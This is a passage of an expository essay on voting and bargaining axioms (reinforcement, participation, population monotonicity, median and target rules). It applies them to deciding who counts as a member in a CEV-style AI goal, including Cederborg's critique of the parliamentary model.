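The theorem implies that a continuous, anonymous and neutral Condorcet rule violates reinforcement. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in the 1970s that the conflict doesn't depend on continuity. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, credit Keyvan Kardel with the following nine-member proof. Six members form a double cycle, with two ranking the options ABC, two BCA and two CAB. The rule must choose something, so suppose A is among the winners (if it is B or C, rename the options). Three newcomers rank ACB, ACB and CAB. They prefer A to C by two to one and A to B unanimously, so on their own they would choose A. By reinforcement, A should win among all nine. But C now beats both A and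 B by five votes to four, so a Condorcet rule has to elect C.

The newcomers' mild preference for A over C doesn't make up for C's existing two-vote lead over A. Their unanimous preference for C over B removes the only defeat that kept C from winning. A group can therefore agree with the core about the best option and still change the result because of how it ranks the others.

Brandt and his co-authors show that the conflict arises for every Condorcet rule once there are eight voters, and they construct a rule that avoids it for up to seven. They found the bound of eight with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula has any solution. If the rule must also be anonymous and neutral, five voters suffice, as the five ballots above show. They can be split into a pair (ABC and BAC) and a cycle (ABC, BCA and CAB). The cycle gives a three-way tie, and the pair gives a tie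 between A and B. C can't win in the pair, because reinforcement would then make C a winner when a CAB voter joins, and in that trio A beats both of the others. Reinforcement therefore requires a tie between A and B among all five voters, but A beats both other options, so a Condorcet rule must elect A alone.

Majority margins add up across electorates, so if A beats every other option in both the core and the borderline group, it also does so in the combined electorate. A Condorcet rule can therefore violate reinforcement only when at least one of the groups has no option that beats all the others.

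### Kemeny's rule

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, show that reinforcement and Condorcet's principle no longer conflict if the rule returns a ranking of all the options and the conditions are adapted to rankings. Together with neutrality and the Pareto property (respecting unanimous preferences), they determine a single rule, Kemeny's rule. For each possible ranking, this rule counts how many of the members' pairwise preferences agree with it, and it returns the ranking with the highest count.

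Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement for rankings because it scores each ranking by a sum over members. It is in effect a scoring rule whose options are whole rankings, and any such rule shares the property. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) studies one that uses the squares of the distances between rankings. Condorcet's principle singles out Kemeny's rule from this group.

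Reinforcement for rankings constrains the combined electorate only when the groups being merged have a winning ranking in common. In the nine-member example, the six members in the double cycle produce a tie between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the three newcomers produce ACB. No ranking is shared, so the condition allows the union's result, CAB. Option A is first in the newcomers' ranking and in one of the core's, yet C is first in the union's. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) distinguishes reinforcement for rankings from the much stronger condition on choices, which Kemeny's rule violates. The weaker condition is useful to someone who wants an ordered list of priorities. When the group must choose a single course of action, only the top of the list matters, and the union can still reject an option that was a winner in both groups.

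### Joining and losing

The participation axiom also conflicts with majority rule. In 1988 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that with four or more options and enough voters, every Condorcet rule that returns a single winner sometimes gives a voter a worse outcome for voting than for staying home.

The following example uses maximin, also called minimax, which elects the option whose worst defeat in pairwise votes is the smallest. An option that beats all others has no defeats, so maximin is a Condorcet rule. The core has 600 members, of whom 100 rank ABDC, 100 rank DCAB, 202 rank BDCA and 198 rank CABD. Ten people who all rank ABCD then join.

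| Option | Heaviest defeat in the core | Heaviest defeat after ten ABCD voters join |
|---|---|---|
| A | to C, by 400 | to C, by 390 |
| B | to A, by 196 | to A, by 206 |
| C | to D, by 204 | to D, by 194 |
| D | to B, by 400 | to B, by 410 |

The core elects B. Adding the ten newcomers makes C the winner, although all ten prefer B to C. They rank A first, which widens B's defeat by A, and D last, which narrows C's defeat by D. Their preference for B over C has no effect, because neither defeat is between B and C. Five newcomers would have been enough to elect C, and four would have produced a tie.

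Every Condorcet rule, not just maximin, violates participation in some election. Moulin's proof needed 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced this to 12 and showed that 12 is the minimum. Their proof adds and removes voters, using participation to limit how the winner can change at each step.

The proof starts with ten voters, of whom two rank the candidates ABDC, two DCAB, three BDCA and three CABD. Exchanging A with D and B with C leaves this list the same, so we can assume that the rule chooses A or B, since the case where it chooses C or D is symmetric. Two voters with the ranking ABCD then join. The winner must still be A or B, because otherwise one of the new voters would have done better by not voting.

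Suppose now that A wins. If two BDCA voters leave, A must still win, because they rank A last and would otherwise have gained by leaving. If an ACDB voter then joins, A must again still win. But in the resulting electorate of 11, C beats every other option by six votes to five, so a Condorcet rule must choose C.

Suppose instead that the winner is B. If a DCAB voter leaves, B still wins, because that voter ranks B last. Two CABD voters then leave. The winner must now be B or D, because these voters prefer A and C to B and would gain by leaving if either won. If the winner is B, let two BACD voters join. B must still win, but A now beats every other candidate. If the winner is D, let an ABCD voter leave and three DCBA voters join. D must still win, but B now beats every other candidate. Every case ends in a contradiction, and the electorate never has more than 12 members.

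For up to 11 voters and four options, the same authors' SAT solver found a Condorcet rule that satisfies participation. The rule is a table with 1,204,215 entries, one for each possible pattern of majority margins, and it picks a maximin winner in 99.8% of them. A committee of up to 11 can therefore have both properties by using the table, but an electorate of billions can't. Rules that must always pick a maximin winner can't satisfy participation once there are seven voters, and rules that must pick the top of a Kemeny ranking can't once there are four.

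Several authors have tried weaker requirements, such as that casting a ballot should never make its first-ranked option lose or its last-ranked option win. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (2014) proves that every Condorcet rule violates both of these if there are at least four options and voters may express indifference. Peters (2017) shows in *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* that, even when the electorate is fixed, any Condorcet rule with four or more options sometimes gives a voter a better result for reversing their true ranking. Reversing a ballot amounts to leaving and coming back with the opposite preferences, so a rule that satisfied participation could never reward it.

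Some voting rules avoid the paradox if the requirements are weakened. *Strategic Abstention based on Preference Extensions* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is true of some Condorcet rules that can return several winners, provided a voter counts as worse off only when the comparison is clear however the tie is broken. The paper also reports earlier work showing that participation is compatible with a weaker Condorcet principle that protects only options backed by a supermajority. Lotteries don't help much on the strictest reading, which requires that voting never worsen a voter's chances for any utilities that fit their ranking. Brandt, Geist and Peters find that the limit for that version is again 11 voters.

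### Three options

With exactly three options, every Condorcet rule violates reinforcement, as the nine-member example shows, but a Condorcet rule can avoid the no-show paradox. Moulin had already proved that maximin does so when a fixed order settles ties.

Brandt, Dong and Peters prove that, with three options, every homogeneous Condorcet rule that avoids the no-show paradox picks its winners from among the maximin winners. For rules that can return ties, they assume that voters judge a set of winners by the member they like best. Several familiar rules, including Kemeny's, coincide with maximin when there are three options, so they avoid the paradox. Some rules that break maximin's ties also avoid it, such as the one Edward Nanson proposed in the 1880s, which discards the options with average or below-average Borda scores and repeats the count among those that remain.

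A stricter variant of Nanson's rule, which discards only options with below-average Borda scores, also always chooses a maximin winner. But under this variant, a winning option can lose when someone who ranks it first joins. Suppose two members rank ACB, two BAC and two CBA, so the three options tie and all win. If a seventh member then joins who ranks CAB, B's Borda score is now below the average and B drops out. A then beats C by four votes to three.

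Like violations of reinforcement, no-show paradoxes can't occur when some option beats all others before the change and some option, perhaps a different one, does so after it. If X beats everything without a newcomer and Y beats everything with them, the newcomer must prefer Y to X. The paradoxes therefore require a majority cycle or a tie, and violations of reinforcement are uncommon in simulations with three options. Both problems are a poor reason to reject majority rule where people broadly agree, but the guarantee is missing when majority preferences form a cycle.

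### Direction and size

The four axioms restrict the direction of a change but not its size, so a rule that satisfies all four can still be unstable when membership is in doubt. Plurality satisfies them, and an earlier example showed how a group of 1% can use it to elect an option that most of the core ranks last. When two options are tied, one person is enough to do this. Suppose that 2.8 billion members of the core rank the options ACB, 2.8 billion BAC and 2.4 billion CAB. A and B tie for first places, and a chair settles the tie in favour of A. If one more person joins and ranks B first, B wins outright, although 5.2 billion of the eight billion core members, or 65%, rank it last.

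The change violates none of the axioms. Participation holds because the newcomer gets their favourite, and continuity allows any group, however small, to break a tie. Reinforcement even requires the change. Before the chair's decision, the core's winners are A and B, and the newcomer alone would choose B, so B is the only winner the core and the newcomer have in common.

Other rules react very differently to the same core.

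| Rule | Result in the core, in billions | Newcomers needed to replace A | As a share of the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 2.8, B 2.8, C 2.4 | 1 | about 0.0000000001 |
| Borda | A 5.4, C 3.8, B 2.8 | just over 1.6 billion | just over 0.2 |
| Any Condorcet rule | A beats B by 5.2 to 2.8 and C by 5.6 to 2.4 | just over 2.4 billion | just over 0.3 |

The most stable rules for this core are those that violate reinforcement and, when there is a fourth option, participation. This depends partly on the choice of example, since a Condorcet rule would be just as unstable as plurality if the core split almost evenly between A and B. But the example shows that a designer can't infer a rule's stability from the axioms it satisfies.

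If a rule satisfies reinforcement, admitting a group that would by itself choose the same option as the existing electorate doesn't change the choice. This holds whatever the group's size or the strength of its preferences, so neither has to be measured. For example, if the copies of a digital mind would by themselves choose what the core chooses, admitting them leaves the choice unchanged, whether there are ten or ten billion.

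This can settle many questions about membership at once. Suppose it is unclear whether to count cryonics patients, embryos and people with extensive brain implants. Including or excluding each group gives eight possible electorates. If the core and the three groups would each choose A separately, all eight electorates choose A, so four checks replace eight. With 20 doubtful groups, 21 checks replace more than a million. The same holds for a gradual series, such as the earlier ordering of people by their share of artificial brain tissue. If every band in the series would choose A, the result is A wherever the line is drawn. Under a Condorcet rule, the checks are conclusive only if A beats every other option in each group, which is a stricter condition than each group choosing A.

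When the groups disagree, reinforcement doesn't restrict the combined choice, which may be an option that neither group chose. Suppose a core of 1,000 members gives A an average score of 0.60, C 0.58 and B 0.10, and 100 borderline members give B 0.90, C 0.85 and A 0.10. The core chooses A and the borderline group chooses B. Together they give C 665 points, A 610 and B 190, so C wins. Such a compromise may well be a good result, but it means we can't assume that the outcome will be one of the two groups' choices.

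Participation removes one incentive to argue dishonestly about who is a member. In the maximin example, the ten ABCD voters would do better to claim they are not members, and anyone who prefers C to B has a reason to insist that they are. Under a scoring rule that never gives a lower-ranked candidate more points, no one gains from being left out. This guarantee covers one person joining while the rest of the electorate stays fixed. If nine newcomers want B and a tenth wants A, the tenth can still end up worse off when all ten join. Participation also does not protect existing members; a separate condition, population monotonicity, addresses that.

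## Rules that look for agreement: bargaining, vetoes and defaults

Population monotonicity requires that when newcomers join a group, no existing member gains while another loses. The economist William Thomson introduced the condition in 1983 for groups that bargain over how to share something. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a chapter of a book he wrote with Terje Lensberg, describes the kind of case he had in mind. A group has agreed on a division, and someone arrives whose claims are as legitimate as everyone else's, while the group's opportunities stay the same. Some existing members usually lose something by making room, but others could gain, which the condition forbids.

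The condition is very strict when there are only two options. If some of the core prefer A and others prefer B, any switch helps one side and hurts the other, so newcomers may never cause one. They may change the outcome only if nobody in the core gains, for example when the core unanimously prefers A and the outcome switches to B. Majority rule violates the condition whenever the core is divided and newcomers change the result. There is more room for compromise when the members can divide something among themselves.

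### Sharing a room

Bargaining theory describes a problem by the combinations of benefits the members can reach together and by the fallback, what each member gets if they fail to agree. A bargaining solution selects one of these combinations. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the members' gains over the fallback. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each member the same fraction of the largest gain that member could get.

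Suppose Ann and Ben share a room that is open for 12 hours a day. Ann wants to drum and Ben wants silence to read. If they don't agree, the room stays locked. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each of them six hours. Then Cara arrives and wants silence to sleep, so she and Ben can use the same hours. If Ann drums for d hours, the Nash solution maximizes d × (12 − d) × (12 − d), and the best d is 4. Ann's time falls from six hours to four and Ben's rises from six to eight, which violates population monotonicity. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person half of their 12-hour maximum, so Ann and Ben keep their six hours and Cara also gets six.

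The example is an instance of a theorem in Thomson's 1983 paper *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*. Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies population monotonicity together with four other conditions. The agreement must waste nothing (Pareto optimality), must not depend on the units used to measure each person's utility (scale invariance), must not change abruptly when the problem changes slightly (continuity) and must treat everyone alike (anonymity). The Nash solution satisfies these four conditions, so it must violate population monotonicity in some cases.

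Solidarity doesn't make the change small, however. Suppose eight billion people all want to drum, so the room is noisy for all 12 hours. Then one person who wants silence joins. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone half of their maximum, so each of the eight billion drummers loses six hours. This satisfies population monotonicity because they all lose equally. The solution also satisfies continuity, which applies to problems with a fixed number of people. Further newcomers on either side change nothing.

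The Nash solution would give the newcomer about five millionths of a second. In this example it divides the hours in proportion to the number of people on each side, so a borderline group with share f can move the division by at most f/(1 + f) of the day. For the 100 million disputed members, that is about nine minutes. Someone choosing between the two solutions must therefore decide whether it matters more that existing members gain or lose together or that a few newcomers can take only a little time from them.

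The Nash solution also preserves the remaining members' shares when some members leave with what the agreement gave them and the others bargain again over what remains. Thomson, discussing a theorem that Lensberg proved in 1988, calls this property consistency, a use of the word unrelated to Young's. Suppose Cara leaves but keeps her eight hours of guaranteed silence. Ann can now drum for at most four hours, and the Nash solution still gives her four and Ben eight.

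The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails this test. If Cara leaves with six guaranteed hours of silence, Ann's maximum falls to six hours while Ben's stays at 12. Giving each the same fraction of their maximum now means four hours for Ann and eight for Ben, although six each is still possible. The change also violates independence, which *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* informally explains as the requirement that the chosen agreement stay the same if only other options disappear. Giving up scale invariance makes it possible to have both independence and population monotonicity. This leads to the egalitarian solution, which gives everyone equal gains and therefore needs a common scale for measuring them.

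### A target on a line

Many collective decisions choose a point on a line, such as a tax rate or the percentage of Earth's land to leave wild. Preferences are single-peaked if each member has a favourite point, called a peak, and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. The efficient outcomes are then those from the lowest peak to the highest, because everyone would prefer the nearest end of that range to any point outside it.

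Ching and Thomson (1993), in *Population-Monotonic Solutions in Public Good Economies with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that the rules satisfying both efficiency and population monotonicity are exactly the target rules. As Klaus and Protopapas (2020) define it in *Solidarity for public goods under single-peaked preferences*, a target rule chooses a fixed target if that target lies between the lowest and highest peaks, and otherwise chooses the peak nearest to it.

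Suppose the target is 30% wild land. If the core's peaks run from 20% to 60%, the outcome is 30%, and no group of newcomers can change it, whatever its size or preferences. If the core's peaks run from 40% to 60%, the outcome is 40%. A newcomer with a peak at 10% would lower it to 30%, but adding a billion more people with the same peak wouldn't lower it further.

The proof is short if the line has two ends. The core's outcome is efficient, so no change can help some of its members without hurting others. Under population monotonicity, newcomers can't help some members while hurting others, so they can never help any of them. If the newcomers' peaks lie within the core's range, the new outcome is also efficient for the core, so it can't be worse for any member either. Everyone in the core must then be indifferent between the two outcomes. The person with the lowest peak always prefers the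 lower of two points in the range, so the two outcomes must be the same. The outcome therefore depends only on the lowest and highest peaks.

Let t be the outcome when the peaks extend from one end of the line to the other. If an electorate's range includes t, adding one person with a peak at each end makes the outcome t. This was also efficient for the original members, so by the same reasoning their outcome was already t. The remaining case is a range that lies entirely on one side of t. Suppose t is 30%, the peaks run from 40% to 60% and the rule chooses 45%. Adding a person with a peak at 30% would change the outcome to 30%. Since only the peaks matter, the person with a peak at 40% could prefer 30% to 45%. That person would gain from the newcomer's arrival, which is impossible. The same argument rules out everything except 40%.

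The rule achieves this stability by ignoring how many people hold each view. If eight billion people want 60% and one wants 20%, the outcome is the target, 30%. The rule protects the majority from newcomers only because it gives the majority so little influence. Even then the outcome isn't always stable, since it would be 60% if that one person turned out not to be a member. A target at the end of the line is worse, because the rule then always chooses the lowest peak or always the highest, and one newcomer with an extreme view can move the outcome a long way. A doubtful member can't affect the outcome as long as there are undisputed members on both sides of the target.

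Somebody also has to choose the target. Klaus and Protopapas point out that a rule that always returns the same outcome satisfies population monotonicity but not efficiency. A target rule changes such a constant rule only as much as needed to make it efficient.

Similar results hold for other kinds of decision. Klaus and Protopapas prove that if a rule may choose a set of points, it must have a target interval instead of a target point. Earlier work they survey found that efficient and population-monotonic rules for ranking options are built around a fixed status-quo ranking. For locations on a circle, no rule is both efficient and population-monotonic.

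Target rules also arise without any assumption about solidarity. De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, allow some members to be indifferent among all the points, which can represent abstaining. They require that every point be the outcome for some set of preferences, and that no member or pair of members can gain by misreporting their preferences. With at least three members, only target rules meet these requirements, plus a default point for when everyone abstains. Guarding against misreporting can therefore lead to nearly the same rule as guarding against unequal effects of newcomers.

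### Thresholds and defaults

Constitutions often use a less extreme way to favour a fixed outcome. They keep a default unless a large enough majority supports changing it. Let an action go ahead if at least a share q of the members support it, and let everyone who doesn't support it count against it. Suppose a share p of the core supports the action, and a borderline group joins in which a share x supports it. Support among everyone is then

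(p + f × x) / (1 + f),

which differs from p by f × (x − p) / (1 + f), and so by at most f/(1 + f). For the 100 million disputed members, the limit is about 1.2 percentage points.

The group can start an action only if p is at least q − f × (1 − q), and can stop one only if p is below q + f × q. It can therefore change the outcome only when p is in a window of width f, whatever the threshold. With a threshold of two-thirds and f = 0.0125, the window runs from 66.25% to 67.5%. Most of the window lies above the threshold, so the group has more opportunities to stop an action than to start one. With a threshold of 90%, it has nine times as many opportunities to stop an action as to start one.

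A threshold above one half also makes it hard to replace an action with its opposite. If the core adopts A, at most 1 − q of it supports the opposite action B. Even if the whole borderline group supports B, the group needs

f ≥ (2q − 1) / (1 − q)

to bring B up to the threshold. The table shows how large this is, along with the window for the 100 million disputed members.

| Threshold q | Core support at which a group with f = 0.0125 can matter | Smallest f that could replace an action with its opposite |
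|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.4% to 51.6% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 59.5% to 60.8% | 0.5 |
| Two-thirds | 66.3% to 67.5% | 1 |
| 75% | 74.7% to 75.9% | 2 |
| 90% | 89.9% to 91.1% | 8 |

With a two-thirds threshold, the group would have to be as large as the core to change the outcome from A to B. A smaller group can at most change it from A to the default, or from the default to A or B.

The value of this protection depends on the default. If the action is a cure for a disease, losing it could matter as much as any reversal of policy. The result also assumes that people support at most one of the two actions. Suppose 80% of the core would prefer either of two plans for rebuilding cities to no plan. Both plans pass the threshold, so another rule has to choose between them, and a small group may be able to change that choice.

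Unanimity is the case q = 1. The formulas then imply that newcomers can never start an action that the core didn't already support unanimously, and that a single newcomer can stop any action. With only one action and a default, the rule satisfies population monotonicity, because a newcomer can change the outcome only by blocking something everyone in the core wanted, which leaves them all worse off. A core of billions would rarely be unanimous, though. If each of eight billion people had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, they would all agree on about one proposal in 3,000. On the rest, newcomers would change nothing because the core had already blocked the proposal.

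### Coherence as a threshold

CEV's requirement of coherence resembles a supermajority rule whose default is to leave matters alone. Unlike such a rule, it takes into account how strong people's wishes are, and its threshold depends on what the AI would do. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for opposition to defeat coherence than for agreement to create it. He proposed that the AI should need little consensus to rule out a narrow slice of humanity's possible futures, but a great deal to steer humanity into one.

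Yudkowsky illustrates this by supposing there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but that it probably does justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Any action can be redescribed as preventing something, but measuring how wide a slice of possible futures the action leaves open resolves much of this problem. Preventing every future except one steers humanity into that one, so it would need a large consensus under either description. Cases in which the possible futures divide about evenly are harder, because neither side is narrow.

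Suppose, for illustration, that the AI prevents something if 30% of humanity objects to it and brings something about if 80% supports it. The 100 million disputed members could then change a decision about prevention if between 29.1% and 30.4% of the core objected, and a decision about positive action if between 79.8% and 81% of the core supported it. In most of the first range, they would cause a prevention that the core alone wouldn't have triggered, and in most of the second, they would stop an action that the core alone would have approved. A mistake about membership would therefore more often lead to a missed opportunity than bring about something the core had not approved.

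Counting strength of preference widens the windows. Yudkowsky's figures of a strong 10% against a weak 60% give one strong supporter the weight of six weak ones. Suppose 70% of the core mildly support an action, the rest mildly oppose it, and the threshold is two-thirds. Suppose also that the 100 million disputed members all oppose the action. If everyone counts equally, support falls to 69.1% and the action goes ahead. If each disputed member weighs six times as much as a member of the core, support falls to 65.1% and the action fails. Replacing the action with its opposite would still take a group with that sixfold weight more than 18% the size of the core, even if everyone in the core who opposes the action supports the opposite.

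Yudkowsky sets no upper limit on how far strength can multiply a person's weight, so there is no limit on what a small group could do. The Arbital entry treats this power as an advantage because a small minority could protect animals, which most people would gain little from hurting. But a small minority could also block something harmless that everyone else only mildly wanted.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky later added second thoughts about putting these rules into the AI's starting procedure. He had written the rules to describe a good place to live, but the starting procedure was meant to find out what procedure humanity would want instead. With rules that demand broad agreement, humanity might need "unrealistic unanimity" to replace the programmers' first attempt with something much better. He was especially wary of building in compromise, because people who wanted to remove it would have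 to compromise about how to do so. He therefore reclassified the rules as "auxiliary dynamics", which the starting procedure should include only if they don't obstruct such changes.

The features that worried Yudkowsky are the ones that make the result stable. A high threshold makes the default hard to leave, which protects the result from small changes in membership but also protects the programmers' mistakes from correction. Without the thresholds, the limits calculated above no longer hold. A designer could set a high threshold for irreversible actions and a lower one for changes to the procedure itself, but then a small group could more easily change the procedure, including the high threshold.

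Leaving things as they are isn't always possible, either. The Arbital entry describes two people who want juice from someone who can bring only one kind. If there is no juice that both would like, it suggests one that the first person likes and the second is lukewarm about, with a coin flip or something similar to decide whose preference is met. Choosing by chance seems fair, and one version of CEV has a similar fallback.

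### When the fallback is a random dictator

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "parliamentary model" in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, where they negotiate and vote. The Arbital entry adapts the model to CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories. The delegates must negotiate as if each proposal's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, though in fact the proposal with the most votes wins. Without this pretence, a narrow majority would have no reason to make concessions.

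Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals an advanced AI should have, found a serious flaw in this version. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he imagines a tiny number of fanatics who believe everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment, since they must assume that even a few votes give it some chance. The heretics' delegates must assume the same, so they will offer to vote for a lesser punishment if the fanatics' delegates do too. The parliament then adopts the lesser punishment by an overwhelming majority, and it can still be horrifying as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

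Yudkowsky accepted the objection in his 2023 note to the Arbital entry, the source of the earlier example in which Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. The same numbers show how few fanatics it takes. For ordinary members, Heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0 and Hell is worth −100. Suppose a share s of the members are what he calls spoilants, people who sincerely want Hell for everyone else. If a randomly chosen member became dictator, an ordinary member could expect

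(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−100) = 1 − 101s.

The fallback is worth zero to ordinary members when s is 1/101, just under 1%. At exactly 1%, it is worth −0.01, so they would rather have nothing. The spoilants could then demand every resource in the universe in return for leaving the others unharmed, and the others would agree.

Each additional spoilant lowers the value of everyone else's fallback, so the effect doesn't depend on a close decision. In a vote, by contrast, a borderline group can change the result only if the core is nearly evenly divided or close to a threshold. If 0.5% of the core are spoilants, the fallback is worth 0.495. Adding a borderline group of 40 million spoilants to a core of eight billion (f = 0.005) lowers it to about −0.005.

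The share at which the fallback becomes worthless is 1/(1 + h), where h is how many times worse Hell is than Heaven is good. If h is a million, about one spoilant per million people is enough. If h exceeds eight billion, a single spoilant is enough. One reply is that spoilants might stop wanting Hell for others once the AI has extrapolated their wishes, because they would know more and have thought for longer. Cederborg assumes that some would still want it. For the reply to work, it would have to be right about nearly everyone, and the worse the outcomes the AI can produce, the fewer exceptions there can be.

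The problem doesn't require extreme outcomes either. A reader who reviewed Cederborg's post pointed out that it would also arise among five people dividing up cake and spankings if one of them is a sadist. If a spanking is four times as bad as cake is good, then with s at one-fifth the other four lose everything they could gain. The same reader doubted that the final values of a real superintelligence would be as clean and easy to analyse as this version of CEV. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to specify the procedure in advance.

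### Other fallbacks

Yudkowsky wrote that the problem was "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start negotiations from a random dictator, and that anyone who couldn't reliably see it, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. His note doesn't propose another starting point. The obvious alternatives are to do nothing unless everyone agrees, or to do nothing unless a supermajority does. The table shows what an ordinary member would get under each if all ordinary members want Heaven and all spoilants prefer Hell for the others to nothing, and nothing to Heaven. It also assumes that the two groups' wishes are exactly opposed, so no bargain can improve on the random dictator for both.

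| Share of spoilants | Random dictator | Nothing unless all agree | Nothing unless two-thirds agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One person in eight billion | just under 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 0 | 1 |
| 2% | −1.02 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | −39.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −69.7 | 0 | −100 |

Requiring unanimity guarantees that nobody ends up worse off than with nothing, but one spoilant is enough to prevent any improvement. As long as spoilants make up less than about 1% of members, a random dictator is better for ordinary members than unanimity. The two-thirds rule is best for them until spoilants exceed one-third, but it would let any group of two-thirds do whatever it liked to the rest. Cederborg cites the similar danger of an unrestrained majority as a reason not to simply drop the pretence that chance will settle the vote.

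Cederborg traces the problem to the parliament adopting preferences about a person, whom he calls Steve, without giving Steve any meaningful influence over which ones it adopts. He proposes to count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it, and to apply the same rule to everyone. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would then not count, so they would have nothing to threaten with. He concludes that, without such a rule, any AI that does what a group wants is an extreme risk to each individual in the group.

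The table suggests that this conclusion is partly right. A different fallback removes the power of a 1% minority without giving any individual special control, so the flaw he found doesn't affect every way of combining a group's wishes. But the last row shows that his rule protects against a hostile group large enough to overcome ordinary supermajority voting.

His rule needs a way to decide which preferences are about whom. Suppose Steve wants to create artificial people and hurt them, and others want to stop him. Their wish concerns Steve, who wouldn't approve of counting it, but it also concerns his victims. Ignoring the wish would protect Steve at the victims' expense, but counting it would require explaining why similar reasons don't justify counting other wishes to restrict people.

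The rule also makes inclusion matter more to individuals whose status is in doubt, because it protects only those whose wishes the AI combines. If the AI wrongly left out a digital mind, ordinary members of the core would lose little, but the digital mind would lose its protection against everyone else's preferences about it. Under a plain vote, it would lose only one vote among billions.

Cederborg has written more about the problem in later posts, including *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis* (September 2024) and *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (January 2025). He points out that nobody noticed the flaw in the parliamentary version for over a decade, so he argues that such proposals need much more scrutiny before anyone could build them.

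The Arbital entry describes another safeguard, for a different problem. Suppose 90% of extrapolated humanity would endorse a world in which they themselves had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. The entry suggests that the AI work out everyone's combined wishes, then ask whether the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, would accept the result on reflection. The contributors could accept or reject it but not change it. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the process after discarding every part of people's extrapolated wishes that would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power. The contributors would vote again, and if they rejected the new result, the AI would shut down safely.

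The repeat would discard the spoilants' wishes, so the safeguard also helps against Cederborg's fanatics, provided the contributors reject the original result. But the safeguard could magnify the effect of a small change in membership. If the combined wishes of the core were barely acceptable to the contributors, adding a small borderline group could make them unacceptable. The AI would then discard the wishes of far more people than had joined, possibly 90% of humanity in the entry's scenario. The contributors are a second electorate, and membership in it can also be doubtful, as with an investor who withdrew or a researcher whose early work others used. This electorate is much smaller, so each doubtful case is a larger share of it. Among 1,000 equal contributors, one doubtful case has f = 0.001, about eight million times the share of one doubtful human among eight billion.

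## Rules designed to limit the effect of newcomers

A target rule keeps newcomers from moving the outcome by making it depend very little on how many people hold each view. Medians, lotteries and several other kinds of rule give more weight to those numbers but still limit a small group's influence. These limits have disadvantages, usually for the core.

### Medians

When the options lie along a line, the median rule sorts the members by their favourite points and chooses the middle one. Suppose a borderline group joins whose size is a share f of the core, and all of its members want the top end of the line. The new median is the point with a share (1 + f)/2 of the core at or below it, instead of one half. For the 100 million disputed members this share is 50.625%, so the median moves past 50 million people in the core. It would move equally far if the newcomers' favourite points were only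 slightly above the new median, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

How far the outcome moves depends on how closely core members' peaks are spaced around the median. If the core's preferred percentages of wild land are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, moving the median past 50 million core members raises the outcome from 50% to 50.6%. But if 4.02 billion core members want 20% and 3.98 billion want 60%, the same shift raises the outcome from 20% for the core alone to 60% for everyone, because nobody's peak lies in between.

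Taking the average of the peaks avoids the jump but rewards exaggeration. Someone who wants 60% and expects an average of 40% can pull the average closer to 60% by asking for 100%. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed which rules treat everyone alike and never reward reporting a false peak. Each of these rules adds some fixed extra ballots, which he called phantom voters, to the members' peaks and takes the median.

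The number of phantoms changes with the size of the electorate, so it isn't obvious how these generalized medians respond to newcomers. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) solves this by describing each rule with a curve. The curve gives the outcome when a share s of the members want the top end of the line and the rest want the bottom end. The ordinary median's curve stays at the bottom until s reaches one half and then jumps to the top. A target rule's curve equals the target for every s strictly between 0 and 1. The linear median's curve rises steadily, so if 60% of members want all land to be wild and 40% want none, the outcome is 60%.

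The curve also determines the outcome for every other set of peaks. The outcome is the highest point y for which the curve's value at the share of members with peaks at or above y is at least y. In the divided core above, 49.75% of members have peaks above 20%, so the outcome under the linear median is 49.75% wild land.

Jennings and colleagues prove that a generalized median that treats everyone alike satisfies reinforcement exactly when it uses the same curve for electorates of every size. Such a rule also satisfies participation if it can return every point on the line. It is continuous with respect to new members exactly when its curve has no jumps. The ordinary median's curve has a jump, so it isn't continuous. If half the members want 20% and half want 60%, one newcomer can set the result at either figure, however many copies of the electorate there are.

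A smooth curve also limits how far the result can move. A borderline group can change the share of members with peaks above any given point by at most f/(1 + f), so it can move the linear median by at most f/(1 + f) of the length of the line. For the 100 million, that is about 1.2 percentage points. The table shows the result when all 100 million want 100%.

| Rule | Core with evenly spread peaks | Core divided between 20% and 60% |
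|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% to 50.6% | 39.9% to 40.6% |
| Ordinary median | 50% to 50.6% | 20% to 60% |
| Linear median | 50% to 50.3% | 49.8% to 50.4% |
| Target of 30% | stays at 30% | stays at 30% |

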